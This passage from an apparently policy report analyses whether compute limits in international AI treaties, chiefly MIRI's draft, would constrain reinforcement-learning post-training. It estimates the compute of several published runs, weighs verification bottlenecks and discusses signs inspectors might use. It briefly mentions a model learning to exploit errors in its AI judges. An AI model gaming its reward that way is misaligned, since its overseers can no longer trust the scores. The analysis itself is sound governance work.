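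A limit designed for pretraining can be far too high to affect reinforcement learning. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), therefore sets a separate limit of 10²³ operations on post-training (training after pretraining). It counts any training of a model that existed before the treaty as post-training. Above 10²² operations, a developer would also have to report its code and data and get approval from American and Chinese inspectors. None of the other three proposals sets a numerical limit on post-training, though Miotti and colleagues would require a licence for changes that make a model more capable.

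*Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) gives a formula for estimating the operations in reinforcement learning:

$$C \approx 8NT$$

$N$ is the number of weights the model uses for each token and $T$ is the number of tokens in all its attempts. Generating a token takes about two operations per weight, and training on it takes six.

The table compares several published runs with MIRI's post-training limit. The estimates for DeepSeek-R1 and the Indian-language model assume that their chips ran at 40% of peak speed.

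| Training | Operations | Share of the 10²³ limit |
|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues' 4-billion-weight model | About 10¹⁹ at most | 0.01% |
| Indian-language reasoning model, reinforcement learning | About 10²¹ | 1% |
| Thomson-1.0-Small, reinforcement learning and judges | 8 × 10²² | 80% |
| Thomson-1.0-Large, reinforcement learning and judges | 2 × 10²³ | 200% |
| DeepSeek-R1, all training after V3-Base | About 2 × 10²³ | 200% |

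The figure for the Indian-language model comes from *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), which reports 763 GPU-hours for the released reinforcement learning run. The main phase of continued pretraining took about 25,000 GPU-hours. These figures leave out discarded runs and experiments, so the whole project used more.

The Thomson models are the closest published parallel to what an intelligence agency might build. *Thomson* (2026) describes how their developers took open-weight models, continued pretraining them on private documents, and then trained them with reinforcement learning to research legal questions. Experts wrote the research questions, and AI judges scored the models' reports. The judges accounted for 13% of the operations in the larger model's reinforcement learning and 21% in the smaller one's.

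During the first stage of the smaller model's reinforcement learning, the share of claims that their citations fully supported rose from 47% to 65%. The share without a citation fell from 13% to about 1%, but the share that contradicted their sources hardly changed. The AI judge that supplied the reward also produced these figures, so independent experts might find a smaller improvement.

MIRI's limits would affect both models. Reinforcement learning alone puts the larger one over 10²³. The smaller one exceeds that figure only if its continued pretraining is included, which brings its total to 1.6 × 10²³. Drafters would have to decide whether to add the stages together and whether to count the judges' operations. Neither decision would matter under a limit of 10²⁵ or 10²⁷, because both models are well below those levels.

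### Whether compute or verification runs out first

The formula also shows how many attempts a limit allows. Suppose a state trains a model that uses 37 billion weights per token, as DeepSeek-V3-Base does, and each attempt is 10,000 tokens long. Each attempt then takes about 3 × 10¹⁵ operations, so a limit of 10²³ operations allows about 34 million attempts.

If three experts reviewed every attempt at the pace assumed earlier, grading would occupy about 92,000 people for a year. Ginkgo's laboratory would need about 470 years to run that many tests at the rate of its protein project. Real training uses computing power less efficiently than the formula assumes, and attempts can be longer. But even if each attempt took ten times as many operations, the state would still need about 9,200 graders for a year or 47 years of laboratory work. When people or experiments do the verifying, even the strictest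 proposed cap is far from the main constraint.

A state that trusted AI judges, however, could use its whole compute allowance, because they add only modestly to the computation. A lower cap would then mean less training. The effect of a cap on reinforcement learning therefore depends on how far AI judges can replace people and experiments without teaching the model to exploit the judges' errors.

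### The case for relying on a cap

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives two conditions for a training limit to work. Training advanced models must require large, monitored clusters of chips, and any model that a developer can train below the limit must not be dangerous. Barnett is concerned with catastrophic dangers, but the same conditions apply to a planning model.

Scarce verification supports the second condition in these three fields. Pretraining supplies most of a model's general ability, and a cap on large runs would stop a state from producing a much stronger base model. The state could still use small reinforcement learning runs to make its existing model more reliable, but where good verdicts are scarce, it would struggle to give the model abilities far beyond those it started with. On this view, a cap would prevent most of the danger even if it allowed some reinforcement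 learning.

This argument is strongest for operational planning, where nobody can test many plans against a real enemy. It is weaker for parts of biology where robots or data from past experiments can provide thousands of results. It also assumes that the model weights available when the treaty starts are not already good enough for the use that worries its drafters.

### The case against relying on a cap

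The main objection is to that last assumption. A state may already have open or stolen weights with most of the ability it needs. MIRI's draft treaty counted 50 to 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025. It accepts that governments can't stop people from using those with public weights and aims only to prevent large modifications. *Thomson* argues that further training of an open model can close any remaining gap with the best closed ones, though its developers have an interest in that conclusion.

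*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) focuses on pretraining but predicts substantial danger from further training or use of existing models. A headquarters could benefit from a more reliable version of an existing model, even if it had no new abilities. MIRI chose its treaty's limits to prevent superintelligence, so the treaty could achieve that and still allow this improvement.

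Better methods also weaken a fixed limit. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Work that now takes 10²⁴ operations would take 10²³ after about two years at the slowest rate, or about seven months at the fastest. A better AI judge has a similar effect in fields where good verdicts are scarce, because a state can learn more from the same number of attempts.

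MIRI proposes restricting research as well as compute. Article VIII of its proposed treaty would cover improvements to the methods for creating frontier models. A new reinforcement learning algorithm clearly fits that description, but a better rubric for grading legal or intelligence reports might not. Drafters would have to decide when work on evaluation counts as work on training.

A training cap also doesn't cover improvements that leave the weights unchanged. MIRI's draft excludes prompting from its definition of training methods, so the experiments in which GPT-5 received laboratory results in its prompt would not count as training. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that existing rules based on training compute impose no duties on inference, the use of a trained model. It still describes compute thresholds as useful for identifying models that need closer attention.

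*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes limiting the share of a company's computing power used to improve AI capabilities, for example to 15%. Companies would log all their work, including the attempts made during reinforcement learning, and an independent auditor would check the records. The limit would count many small projects that a limit on single runs misses. But the proposal is for AI companies, and if it were applied to states, a small military project could easily fit within 15% of a large state's computing power.

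Both sides are partly right, and their disagreement depends partly on when the treaty begins. A later cap would leave states with stronger starting models than an early one would, and stronger models need fewer attempts and can be better judges. In either case, a limit would have to be near 10²³ to affect reinforcement learning in these fields, because none of the published runs compared here comes close to 10²⁵.

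### Signs besides chips

Treaty designers could also look for the people, data and equipment that this kind of training needs. Koopmanschap and Barten find that as compute limits get lower, enforcement is most likely to fail at locating undeclared computing capacity. Of the eight proposals they compare, five would protect whistleblowers, four would use interviews or other human intelligence, and only two would monitor where AI researchers work.

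Monitoring researchers may work better for frontier AI than for the projects discussed here. MIRI's draft estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the frontier, and Barnett thinks a government might find it hard to recruit top researchers secretly. Training a downloaded model with a published method requires more common skills. The specialists a state would need to add are graders, such as experienced planners, but a staff college might also hire more planners just to teach more students.

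Other signs have equally ordinary explanations. A new automated laboratory could serve medicine, farming or industry. An army may record its exercises in more detail to train its troops better, and an intelligence agency has good reasons to score its old forecasts. Nouwens proposes judging the PLA's likely progress indirectly from civilian decision-making AI in China, because outsiders lack reliable information about the PLA's forces. Civilian systems would show what Chinese developers can build, but not whether the PLA has adopted it.

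A simple calculation shows how little one ambiguous sign proves. Suppose that 5% of states have a prohibited training project, and that 80% of those states and 40% of the others expand their expert grading. The probability that a state with more graders has a project is then

$$\frac{0.05\times0.80}{0.05\times0.80+0.95\times0.40}\approx 10\%$$

A second sign of the same strength would raise it to about 17% if the two were independent. They often wouldn't be, since a general increase in defence spending could pay for both the graders and a new simulator. Such signs could justify a question or a request for a visit, but they would be a poor basis for an accusation.

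Under MIRI's draft, inspectors could examine the code and data of any declared training run above 10²² operations. The reward usually shows what a model is learning to do, so a reward for binding to a protein or finishing a battle with few losses would be harder to explain away than a delivery of chips. But the protein could be a drug target, and the draft allows exceptions for medical technology.

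Military data would be a harder case. Barnett points out that a state may refuse access to classified AI research whether or not it is breaking the rules. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) predicts severe political obstacles to detailed regulation of AI-enabled devices in areas such as weapons. *Prioritizing Technical Governance Investments* (Trager, 2025) explains that checking someone else's system adds problems of trust and incomplete information that don't arise when checking one's own.

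Inspectors could instead test what a trained model can do. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues that compute limits will need constant adjustment and will eventually need to be combined with tests of capabilities or outputs. For a model trained to plan operations, those tests would also need a verifier. Inspectors from rival states would have to agree on what makes a military plan good, and even the four planners who checked *MA-Bench* often disagreed.
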